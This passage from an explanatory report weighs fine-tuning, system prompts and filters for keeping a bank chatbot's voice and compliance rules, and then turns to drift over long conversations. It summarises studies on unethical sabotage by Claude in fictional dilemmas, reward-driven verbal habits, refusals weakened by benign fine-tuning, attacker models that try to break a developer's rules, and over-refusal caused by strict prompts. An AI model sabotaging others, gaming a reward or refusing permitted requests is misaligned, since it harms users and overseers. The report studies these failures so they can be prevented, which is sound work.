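This is good evidence that fine-tuning can capture a voice, but weaker evidence that a bank should choose it over prompting. No reader compared a fine-tuned excerpt directly with a prompted one. The prompted excerpts came from three models, all from 2024 and now old, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o's original training data also probably included much of these authors' work but little of a savings bank's correspondence. The general readers, who may resemble the bank's customers more than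 the experts do, found the prompted models no worse at style than the professional imitators.

Newer tests make prompting look better. Jung and An asked models to rebuild 294 comments from Korean Wikipedia discussion pages, each by a different author, from a list of content points. On three open models, an adapter trained on up to eight of the author's other comments came closer to the real comment than the same model with eight comments in its prompt. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did about as well as the adapter when it had the same comments in its prompt, and came closer to the original on a measure of shared wording. The comments may have been in its training data, and the study used only automatic scoring. Still, a bank has to choose among the models it can get, and the best ones may be available only through prompting. Most of the prompted models that Gupta and Ishihara tested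 in early 2026 still failed to imitate individual reviewers, so how well prompting works may depend heavily on the model.

Jung and An also tested how much their adapters had learned about each person. They first trained one adapter on many authors, then added a personal one, which brought no further gain in shared wording. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from learning how people write on discussion pages in general. This would matter less for the bank, since a good part of what it wants is a model that writes the way bank staff do in a chat window. It could be a problem if the bank wants to sound different from other banks.

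The prompting method also matters. *AuthorMix* (2026) tested a method that blends several adapters to suit a new author. People judged whether a rewritten sentence sounded more like its target author or its original one. The method did moderately better than ordinary prompting with examples, but no better than STYLL, which first paraphrases the sentence into neutral language and then restyles it using examples of the target author's writing.

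The bank could also have a strong model write the draft and a small adapted model restyle it. *Small Is Enough* (2026) tested this with adapters for individual users. Language-model judges rated how machine-like each text seemed, from 0 to 10. The AI drafts averaged 6.85, the restyled versions 5.34 and human writing 3.47. But the restyling model could alter a rate or drop the disclosure sentence, so the bank would have to run its compliance checks after the restyling.

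### Shifting the scores without changing the weights

Training changes the weights only in order to change the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, leave the weights alone and estimate the change in scores directly. While the model writes, their method adds a correction at each position $t$:

$$z_t' = z_t + \eta \sum_{s} M_{t \leftarrow s}\, r_s$$

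Here $z_t$ holds the model's original scores and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The vector $r_s$ is the correction that supervised training would apply at position $s$ of a sample of the author's writing. It equals $1 - p$ for the token the author used and $-p$ for all the others. The matrix $M_{t \leftarrow s}$ estimates how much a correction at position $s$ of the sample should affect position $t$ of the new text. The software computes this estimate by running the model ten times on both texts, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and recording which scores rise and fall together.

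Zhang and colleagues tested the method on headlines, paper titles and tweets with two models of about 8 billion weights. They measured the share of words that each output had in common with the author's own text. On one model, the average was 0.335 for their method, 0.321 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.271 for a prompt with five examples. The ranking was the same on the other model. Two annotators also compared the style of 50 outputs and on average preferred the new method to fine-tuning in 31 of them, a margin too small to rule out chance. Nobody has shown that the method works on texts as long as an email.

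This method would let the bank replace the sample messages whenever its style changed, without retraining. But the bank would have to run the model itself, because the method needs the repeated runs and the full list of scores, which commercial services don't normally offer. Like training, the method is soft enforcement.

### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

A style reward can also teach a model an unintended habit, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was particularly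 alarmed.

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, users and staff noticed a much bigger increase. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the ChatGPT personality users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that instructed the model to use playful language and not take itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per reply about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

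The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training both words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to produce more of them. Some of these outputs were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to produce them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions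 of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to GPT-5.5's Codex prompt.

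A bank's own reward could encourage phrases that do more damage than a stray mention of goblins. Suppose a reward for warmth gives slightly higher scores to replies containing "rest assured". The model would then produce more sentences like "Rest assured, your savings will grow", which comes close to the implied guarantee that rule 4 forbids. The bank could detect this with OpenAI's method by taking several replies to the same question, separating those with the phrase from those without it, and comparing their average rewards. It would first have to suspect the phrase, though, and OpenAI did so only because users and staff had noticed something odd. The bank could find phrases to test by counting which words have become more frequent since the last version of the model.

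### Weaker refusals and unexpected recall

Fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions, and tested each version with 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 general instructions and answers, it began its reply with advice on researching the bank's security.

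The type of data made a large difference. Three of the datasets contained general instructions with helpful answers, and training adapters on them usually weakened refusals, with median increases of 15 to 22 points in compliance with harmful requests. The other two contained maths problems and medical exam questions, and they changed little, except in one model that became less safe after training on the maths. Cao and colleagues took this division from a 2025 study by Eiras and colleagues, which also found that it mattered for safety. Changing all the weights weakened refusals more than training an adapter did. The two models trained this way on the instruction data complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests.

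Their main finding is that refusals weakened because the information that a request is harmful had less influence on the reply, even though it was still present in the model. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's message, it worked as well as before in every version. At the last token before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals. A bank that only tests whether its model can recognise a harmful request might therefore miss the damage, so it needs to check the model's replies.

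*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that training adapters on the same set of maths problems substantially weakened safety in two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals had held up in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Settings such as the length of training may explain the difference. None of these studies used a company's brand writing, but a bank's chat replies are much closer in form to general instructions and helpful answers than to maths problems, so the bank should expect some weakening until its own tests show otherwise. It can test for this by sending the model the same harmful requests and requests for investment advice before and after training.

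Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its original training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), GPT-4o reproduced 2.5 to more than 15 times as much of the test books' wording after fine-tuning on novels, even when all those novels were by a different author. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a reply to the study, stresses that such tests measure recall of earlier training data, not of the fine-tuning examples. Cleaning the bank's own examples would therefore not prevent this recall. The risk for the bank is probably minor, because short answers about savings accounts give a model much less opportunity to recite a novel.

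### When the lesson doesn't carry over

Models often don't apply the rules they learn in training as widely as intended. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging a competitor's work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the model always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

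They then produced new replies to the same kind of dilemma, this time instructing the model to act on its values while it wrote them and removing the instruction before training. These replies tended to explain why the model was declining, and training on them brought the misbehaviour rate down to about 3%. In an even more efficient dataset, users asked for advice on dilemmas of their own and the model, which faced no dilemma itself, gave careful answers. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the look-alike dilemmas, and gave better results on a broader set of behavioural tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

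Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems. Exclamation marks fit that description, but customers can ask for personal investment advice in endless ways. The bank's examples for rule 3 should therefore probably give a reason for declining, such as "I can't tell you which is right for you, because I don't know what else you have or when you'll need the money." That reason also applies to questions nobody thought to include. This is an analogy, since Anthropic was training its own model on ethics and had far more control over it than a bank would have. Anthropic hasn't solved the problem either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

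The bank therefore needs test questions from a different source than its training questions. If staff write 500 requests for investment advice, train on 400 and test on the other 100, they will learn only how the model handles requests they would think of themselves. Real customers' messages, or questions from people who haven't seen the training set, make a harder and more useful test.

### When a rule changes

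A rule in a prompt or filter can be changed in minutes, but a rule the model has learned stays in its weights until someone retrains it. If the regulator changes the wording of the disclosure sentence, a model that memorised the old wording may keep producing it. The system prompt can supply the new sentence, but it has to override what the model learned in training. Adding a thirteenth competitor to the names the model must avoid is simpler, because the model only lacks practice in avoiding that name.

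Removing an adapter is easy, but it removes everything the adapter added, including the voice. The bank would then have to correct the examples, train a new adapter, and repeat its tests of voice, rules and refusals. It would have to do the same when its supplier retires the underlying model, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. Training is therefore better suited to what changes slowly, such as tone and the reasons behind a rule, while rates, names and required wording are better kept in the prompt and the filters.

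### What training can promise for each rule

Training can at most lower the breach rate for each of the six rules, and that rate is measured on one version of the model with one set of test questions. The bank needs code to check replies against the strict rules anyway, so for those rules training only reduces the number of drafts the code rejects.

| Rule | What training can do | What it can't promise |
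|---|---|---|
| 1. No competitor names | Make the 12 names rare | That none will appear, especially when the customer has just typed one |
| 2. Disclosure sentence | Teach the exact wording, because it recurs throughout the examples | That it will accompany every rate, or that an old version will disappear when the wording changes |
| 3. No personal recommendations | Reduce breaches on questions like those in the examples, and probably on others if the examples give reasons | Any particular breach rate on unfamiliar questions |
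| 4. No implied guarantee | Make common promises such as "you can't lose" less likely | That a reward for warmth won't favour reassuring phrases that imply a guarantee |
| 5. Warm and plain, never jokey | Bring most replies closer to the staff's own writing, which is the use with the best evidence | That it will beat a newer model with a good prompt, or add no new verbal habits |
| 6. No exclamation marks, short sentences | Make both kinds of breach uncommon with perhaps a few hundred examples | That every reply will stay within the limits |

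## Instructions and examples in the prompt

A bank that changes its rates on Monday morning can't retrain a model by lunchtime, but it can edit a system prompt. With a system prompt in place, the probability of the next token is

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ is the customer's message and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ is the reply so far. Training changes $\theta$, and prompting changes $s$. To score the next token, the network draws on all the earlier text, including an instruction several hundred words back. Instructions work because the model's training contained a great many examples of an instruction followed by a reply that obeyed it.

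In the first section's example, an instruction lowered the probability of "Northgate" from 0.2 to 0.002, which cuts the odds from 1:4 to 1:499, a factor of about 125. If the customer has just asked for help with a letter to Northgate, the probability without the instruction might be 0.9 (odds of 9:1). The same factor would only reduce it to about 0.07, so the name would still appear about one time in fifteen. Real instructions don't change the odds by the same factor everywhere, but a rule that holds in ordinary tests can still fail when the customer's own words make the forbidden ones likely.

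### Whose instructions come first

The customer who wants that letter has asked for something the bank forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from knowing which instruction prevails when two conflict. Developers train models to do both. For the second, the software marks each message with the role it came from, and training rewards replies that put the higher role first.

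*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order of priority for messages as system, developer, user, tool. The model's supplier writes the system message, the company that deploys the model writes the developer message, and tool messages carry material such as search results. In OpenAI's terms, the bank's system prompt is therefore a developer message.

The rule has a formal version. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $Q_i$ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$. Going down from the highest role,

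$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap Q_i, \quad \text{or just } R_{i-1} \text{ if the two sets share no reply}$$

The bank's rules forbid the name Northgate, but the customer has asked for a letter that contains it. No reply can satisfy both, so the bank's rules take precedence. The formula doesn't determine whether the model should refuse or write the letter with a gap for the name, though the bank would want the letter with the gap.

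To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues built tasks that each paired a high-priority instruction with a short Python program that checked the reply. An attacker model wrote user messages meant to break the instruction, tried them on the model in training and revised them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that passed the check. The tasks included avoiding competitors and adding a disclaimer, which are close to the bank's rules 1 and 2. The researchers left out anything Python couldn't grade objectively, which excluded judgement calls like rule 3.

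GPT-5 Mini followed the developer over the user in 83% of test conflicts before this training and 95% afterwards. It also stopped refusing harmless requests on tasks from the same family that contained no conflict. But its score for the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so stricter obedience may have reduced some of the quality a brand cares about.

The trained model still failed in one of every twenty conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can give the user's request too much weight internally, even after being trained to put the system prompt first. Ranking also works only between roles. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five ranks because developers fix the role labels during training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted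 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) aims for five ranks, with separate ones for the platform's rules and each user's settings. Neither scheme would rank the bank's six rules against each other if they were all in one message. If "be helpful about our products" conflicts with "no personal recommendations", the prompt has to state which comes first.

### Adjectives and testable rules

Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* recommends putting the brand's voice and tone in the system instructions, along with the prohibited topics. Many companies would begin with something like this:

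> You are the bank's friendly, professional and trustworthy assistant. Be warm and clear. Stay compliant and never give inappropriate financial advice.

Here is a version with testable rules and paired examples:

> You answer customers in the bank's website chat. The one-year account pays 4.1% today.
>
> 1. Never write these names: Northgate (and the 11 others). Write "your current bank" instead.
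> 2. If you mention an interest rate in any form, add this sentence exactly: "Rates can change before you open an account."
> 3. Explain how products work, but don't say what the customer should do. Write "The one-year account is for money you won't need for a year", not "You should put your £8,000 in the one-year account".
> 4. Don't promise or imply a return. Write "Share funds can fall as well as rise", not "Over ten years you'll come out ahead".
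> 5. Use everyday words and contractions. Don't joke about money. Write "The payment didn't go through because the account was £12 short", not "Oops, your wallet's feeling a bit light today".
> 6. Don't use exclamation marks. Keep sentences under 15 words where you can.
>
> Rules 1 to 4 come before helpfulness and tone. If you can answer only part of a question, answer that part and explain why you can't answer the rest.

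The adjectives "friendly" and "professional" don't define a specific style, so the model will interpret them based on its training data, which includes friendly, professional prose from thousands of other companies. Reviewers could also disagree about whether a reply broke the first prompt. The second prompt lets them check a reply rule by rule, and an editor who finds a breach knows which line to change. The prompt sets a lower limit on sentence length than rule 6 does, because the model may miscount.

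Models don't seem to find specific instructions harder to follow than general ones. Xu and colleagues tested three small open models with instructions at three levels: a general aim such as high enthusiasm, a method such as celebratory emphasis, and an exact marker such as the word "hooray". On one model, the combined score for style, instruction-following and fluency stayed around 3 out of 4 at every level. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. Two of the three steering methods scored almost zero when the target was an exact marker but had some success with general aims.

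The same experiment offers some support for paired examples. Adding three pairs of answers, each with one that fitted the instruction and one that didn't, raised the average score from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen 2.5 and from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama 3.1. It made almost no difference on Gemma 2.

Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, tested a prompt similar in structure to the bank's second one, but meant to make Claude Sonnet 4 sound less human. Its seven rules banned the first person, apologies, greetings and similar habits. Some rules included an acceptable sentence and a banned one, such as "The test fails." and "Unfortunately, the test fails." A program found 1,233 phrases of the banned kinds in 390 conversations without the prompt and 33 in 390 conversations with it. With the prompt, 93.1% of conversations contained none. Several of the 33 matches were false alarms,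 such as "could be shorter" in a remark about code.

This is a large effect for less than a page of text. But Miller compared the prompt with no prompt, so the result doesn't show how much better the prompt was than a list of adjectives. The replies were also 49% shorter, and nobody checked whether they had lost anything useful.

### How much of a voice gets through

Telling a model to keep a voice achieves rather little without rules or samples to define that voice. In the study of rewritten personal stories, van Nuenen gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three different instructions. One asked for an improved story, one for a rewrite, and one for an improvement "preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". He measured the change in each marker in units of that marker's normal spread, where 0.8 or more counts as large. The average change was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16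 for "rewrite", which suggests that the word "improve" didn't cause the change. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, the 32% reduction mentioned earlier.

Even so, 85% of the markers moved in the same direction as before. Apart from contractions, the exception was sentence length, which fell for GPT-5.4 and Claude instead of rising. The voice instruction more than halved the changes in word length and emotional vocabulary, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such instructions may be better at stopping models from adding things than at protecting what they tend to remove. If so, the bank would find "no exclamation marks" easier to enforce than "sound like a person talking", which depends on many small words that models tend to cut.

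Samples of the writing give the model much more to go on. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with 400 ordinary authors of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. A model received a summary of a text and had to write the text itself, either from the summary alone (zero-shot) or with five samples of the author's other writing (few-shot). A classifier trained on the authors' real texts then guessed who had written the result. These are the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

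| True author among the classifier's five best guesses | Summary only | With five samples | Author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |

The high scores for news are due in large part to subject matter, since each journalist covers different topics. Emails are the closest of these genres to a bank's messages, and for emails, five samples closed more than half of the gap between a text written from a summary and the author's real writing. Blogs and forum posts, which are more informal, remained much further from the originals.

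Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text worsened the results by this measure. For emails, the average across three models fell from 69% to 36%, although a separate measure based on explicit style features barely changed. The researchers suspect that samples from one narrow topic show too little of an author's range. The bank might therefore do better with a complaint reply, a refusal and a rate enquiry than with five rate enquiries.

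The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do better. In the Korean comment test from the previous section, GPT-6.1 Sol with eight sample comments in its prompt did about as well as a smaller model trained on them.

The bank can also include the model's own failed attempts in the prompt. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with seven texts by one author. The model writes its own version of one of them, with some of the others as samples. It then compares its draft with the author's text and explains how the styles differ. If the draft falls short, the software adds the draft and the explanation to the prompt, then moves on to the next text. It repeats this for several rounds and keeps the prompt that scores best on two further texts. For the bank, an explanation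 might be that the draft opened with thanks for getting in touch, while the staff member's reply opened with the answer.

A language-model judge then chose which text was closer in style to the author's other samples, the model's new text or the author's real one. On student emails and essays, GPT-4o won 21% of these comparisons with ordinary samples in its prompt and 31% with the failed drafts and explanations added. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 43.5% to 54.5%. With the drafts but no explanations, GPT-4o won 23.5% and Claude 3 Sonnet 46%, so most of the gain came from the explanations. The study used only authors whom the judge could identify reliably, and no people rated the final results.

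This experiment also provides the best evidence against describing a style with adjectives. One competing method had the model refine a written instruction automatically, which produced advice such as using "simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary". Texts written with such instructions won none of their comparisons with the author's real writing.

The bank would have to rebuild a prompt of this kind whenever it changed models. GPT-4o won only 18.3% of comparisons with the prompt developed for Claude, fewer than with ordinary samples. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to imitate the failed drafts, which is a reason to test the "Not:" lines in the bank's prompt before relying on them, particularly on a small model.

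### Clearer rules and more refusals

For a rule such as "no personal recommendations", the model has to separate questions it may answer from questions it must decline. A clearer instruction might improve that separation, or it might just make the model decline more often. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguished between the two with signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

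$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The study tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each in a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a default action for doubtful cases. The kind of prompt had a much larger effect on $c$, the models' bias towards answering, than on $d'$, their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The average $c$ was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing. If $d'$ stays at 2.4, a typical value in the study, switching from the first kind to the second raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe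 ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell the requests apart.

The choice of model affected $d'$ far more than the kind of prompt did, with effect sizes of 0.91 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bank whose chatbot keeps confusing information with advice may therefore gain more from a better model than from another rewrite of rule 3. The study included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but with only 28 to 30 requests each, and its requests were about general safety, not company rules.

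Default actions need particular care. Under Google Cloud's sample instructions, the model answers any prompt containing a prohibited topic with "I am unable to help with this request." At the bank, this rule would turn away a customer who asked about a rate and a recommendation in the same message.

### When several rules meet in one question

A customer writes that she is 58 and has £20,000 at Northgate. She asks what the one-year account pays, and whether she should put half the money in the bank's share fund instead. The bank can answer the first question but must not answer the second. COPAL, the test by Liu, Hu and colleagues discussed earlier, consists of messages like hers.

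To build it, they generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules in total. Software broke the rules down into when each one applies, which part of the reply it governs, and what it requires or forbids. It then looked for rules that one realistic question could trigger together. One common pattern is a question with a permitted part and a forbidden part. In others, the chatbot has to check something before it answers, reveal some details but not others, or hand the customer over to someone else. For the bank's customer, the list of what a reply must include and avoid might be:

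| The reply must include | The reply must avoid |
|---|---|
| The 4.1% rate | The name Northgate |
| The disclosure sentence | Any view on how she should split her money |
| The reason the chatbot can't choose for her | Any hint that the fund can't lose money |

A reply is an error if it omits anything on the left or contains anything on the right. This reply would pass: "Our one-year account pays 4.1% today. Rates can change before you open an account. I can't tell you whether to put half in the share fund, because I don't know your plans or your other savings. Share funds can fall as well as rise. One of our advisers can go through the options with you."

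A reply that refused to discuss her savings would be an error, even though it gave no advice. "I can't give personal advice, but most people your age keep the larger part in cash" would also be an error, because it makes a recommendation despite the refusal. In most of the COPAL errors, as in these examples, the chatbot either withheld something the customer was entitled to along with the forbidden part, or gave what it should but also let something forbidden through.

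The only control on the chatbots in the test was a system prompt containing the company's background and all its rules. Liu, Hu and colleagues gave five models the 900 combined questions and simpler versions that each involved only one rule. Error rates were 2.4% to 4.2% on the single-rule versions and 15.9% to 49.3% on the combined ones. A bank that tested its six rules one at a time could therefore badly misjudge how its chatbot would handle this customer.

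Models had difficulty when one rule called for an answer and another restricted it, not simply when there were more rules. The error rate was only 1.3% on questions that involved several unrelated rules, and questions with three interacting rules were no harder than questions with two. Adding the ban on exclamation marks to the bank's disclosure rule should therefore cause few extra errors. Rules that required a check first, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an account, were the hardest for seven of the nine models in the full test.

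GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, with errors on 15.9% of the combined questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had errors on 27.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49.3%. These rates are probably too low, because the judge missed some errors. All nine models predate the summer of 2026, and later ones may do better.

The questions were deliberately difficult, however. When a model wrote questions from the companies' rules without guidance on where chatbots tend to fail, two test models had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 31.9% for the full method. COPAL's percentages therefore don't predict how often a bank's chatbot would make errors in ordinary use.

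Real conversations show the same pattern, though. People labelled 1,000 exchanges from one company's working chatbots, and 47.6% involved more than one policy. Those exchanges had an error rate of 29.0%, compared with 9.4% for exchanges with a single policy, and they produced 79% of the errors. The researchers don't report what controls the company used, so not all the errors can be attributed to prompting.

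The bank could put the model reply above into its system prompt as an example of a partial answer. Its software could also identify which rules a question triggers and repeat only those beside the question. COPAL didn't test either remedy, so the bank would need to test both with its own combined questions.

### Guidance or enforcement

Prompting needs no training data and works with models that a company can reach only through a supplier's service. A long prompt adds to the cost of each reply, but suppliers can store the repeated part and charge less for it. Models also usually follow instructions in the prompt. The five models in COPAL handled a single rule correctly about 96 to 98% of the time.

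Baracaldo's objection to treating prompts as enforcement applies equally to examples of good and bad behaviour, which are also text that the model may or may not follow. Even when nobody is attacking the system, an ordinary mishap such as a missing file can make a model stray from its instructions. She also counts a model and its prompt as a single layer of protection, however carefully the company has trained the model and written the prompt.

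These two assessments are compatible because they depend on how serious a breach is. If 3% of replies are a little stiff, a better prompt is the right remedy and nobody needs a guarantee. But if 3% of the replies that quote a rate lack the disclosure sentence, the bank breaks its own compliance rule each time, and a few lines of code could have prevented it. No such code exists for rules 3 and 4, so the prompt matters more there, though it can't ensure compliance on its own.

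Baracaldo also recommends keeping the definition of a policy separate from the points where software enforces it. The bank could store its 12 names and its disclosure sentence in one file that supplies the wording for both the system prompt and the exact checks. Then, when the regulator changes the sentence, the model would not keep writing a version that the filter rejects.

A well-written prompt can also falsely reassure the people who approve it. It shows regulators and compliance officers what the company wanted, but *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) warns against confusing written instructions with a system's performance. If a regulator asks how the bank prevents personal recommendations, the bank should be able to show test results as well as rule 3. Those tests should include long conversations, because a model can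 follow its prompt less closely as a conversation goes on.

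## Drift within a long conversation

Conversation drift is movement away from the instructed voice or rules within one long conversation. For example, a recently widowed customer asks a bank's chatbot what the one-year account pays. The first replies are warm and plain. Twenty messages later, after she has described her money worries at length, the chatbot writes, "You've been so brave, and your savings are going to be just fine!" That reply implies a guarantee, uses an exclamation mark and is far from plain, yet nobody has changed the model or the prompt. Release drift builds up more slowly, over weeks or months, as the bank changes models, prompts and content.

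The model keeps no memory between replies, so the software resends the system prompt and the whole conversation each time. But by the twentieth message, the system prompt is a short passage at the start of a long text made up mostly of the customer's messages and the model's own earlier replies.

### Asking the same question again

One way to measure drift is to ask the model a fixed probe question before the conversation and again during it. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use an embedding model $E$ to compare the two answers:

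$$\text{drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

Here $A^{(0)}$ is the answer before the conversation and $A^{(t)}$ is the answer after turn $t$. The result is the cosine distance already used to compare styles.

Suppose the bank's probe is "Can I take money out early?" and the answer after 20 turns has a similarity of 0.85 to the first one, which gives a drift of 0.15. Models word the same answer differently each time, so the bank should ask the question several times at the start. If those answers already differ by 0.10 on average, 0.15 is only slightly more than chance variation. An ordinary embedding mostly reflects subject matter and could miss a change from plain to gushing language, so the bank should check style separately. It should also ask the probe in a copy of the conversation so that the question and its answer can't influence later replies.

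### Thinning attention

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an early finding of drift. They had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". They used short programs to score the answers to probe questions. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt significantly less within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

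Their proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation of the next one. The attention weights add up to 1, and the share that goes to the system prompt is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at position $t$. If all weights were equal, a 500-token prompt would receive half the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and a tenth in a text of 5,000.

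The real decline was less smooth. In one attention component of a smaller Llama 2 model, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that declining attention and drift occur together. They then artificially raised the share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. The model followed its prompt better, which fits their explanation, but extra attention to the prompt might help even if something else had caused the drift.

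### The customer's style and the model's default

A model also picks up the style of the person it is talking to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models continue everyday conversations, radio interviews and film dialogue, then compared their lines with the human originals. The models often matched the previous speaker more closely than the human had. For example, they matched the length of the previous message significantly better in 62.5% of comparisons.

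Models trained to follow instructions generally imitated less, but they repeated proper names from the previous message more often than people did, which matters for the ban on competitors' names. These comparisons mainly concern the message just before each reply, so the influence they show may not grow over time.

The third proposed cause is that models revert to the polite, helpful character their developers trained into them. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave three models system prompts that set a sarcastic or cold style, then ran them through 100-turn scripts. A judge compared each reply with what the same model wrote without a style prompt. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4o mini's sarcastic replies were 2.84 points from its default early in the conversation and 1.12 points from it late in the conversation. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed,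 from 3.80 to 3.65. The cold style became warmer on all three models.

Over 100 turns, the sarcastic style moved 1.55 points closer to the default in finance, medicine and mental health as a group, compared with 0.67 points in entertainment. But a sarcastic model could also drift this way by matching the tone of polite users, and this experiment can't fully separate that effect from the pull toward the default.

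Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that when two copies of one model debated for 20 turns, they settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, they also influenced each other's style. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Customers who ask for practical help may see more of this drift. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The characters' style faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the characters about themselves. The conversations fitted easily within the models' limits, so the models still had their instructions, but they were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection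 of real chats. The bank should therefore concentrate its tests on the lengths its customers reach.

The bank's voice is already close to most models' default, so drift toward that default may do little harm in ordinary chats. It would matter more if the bank wanted a restrained tone, for example in messages about missed payments.

### What the conversation is about

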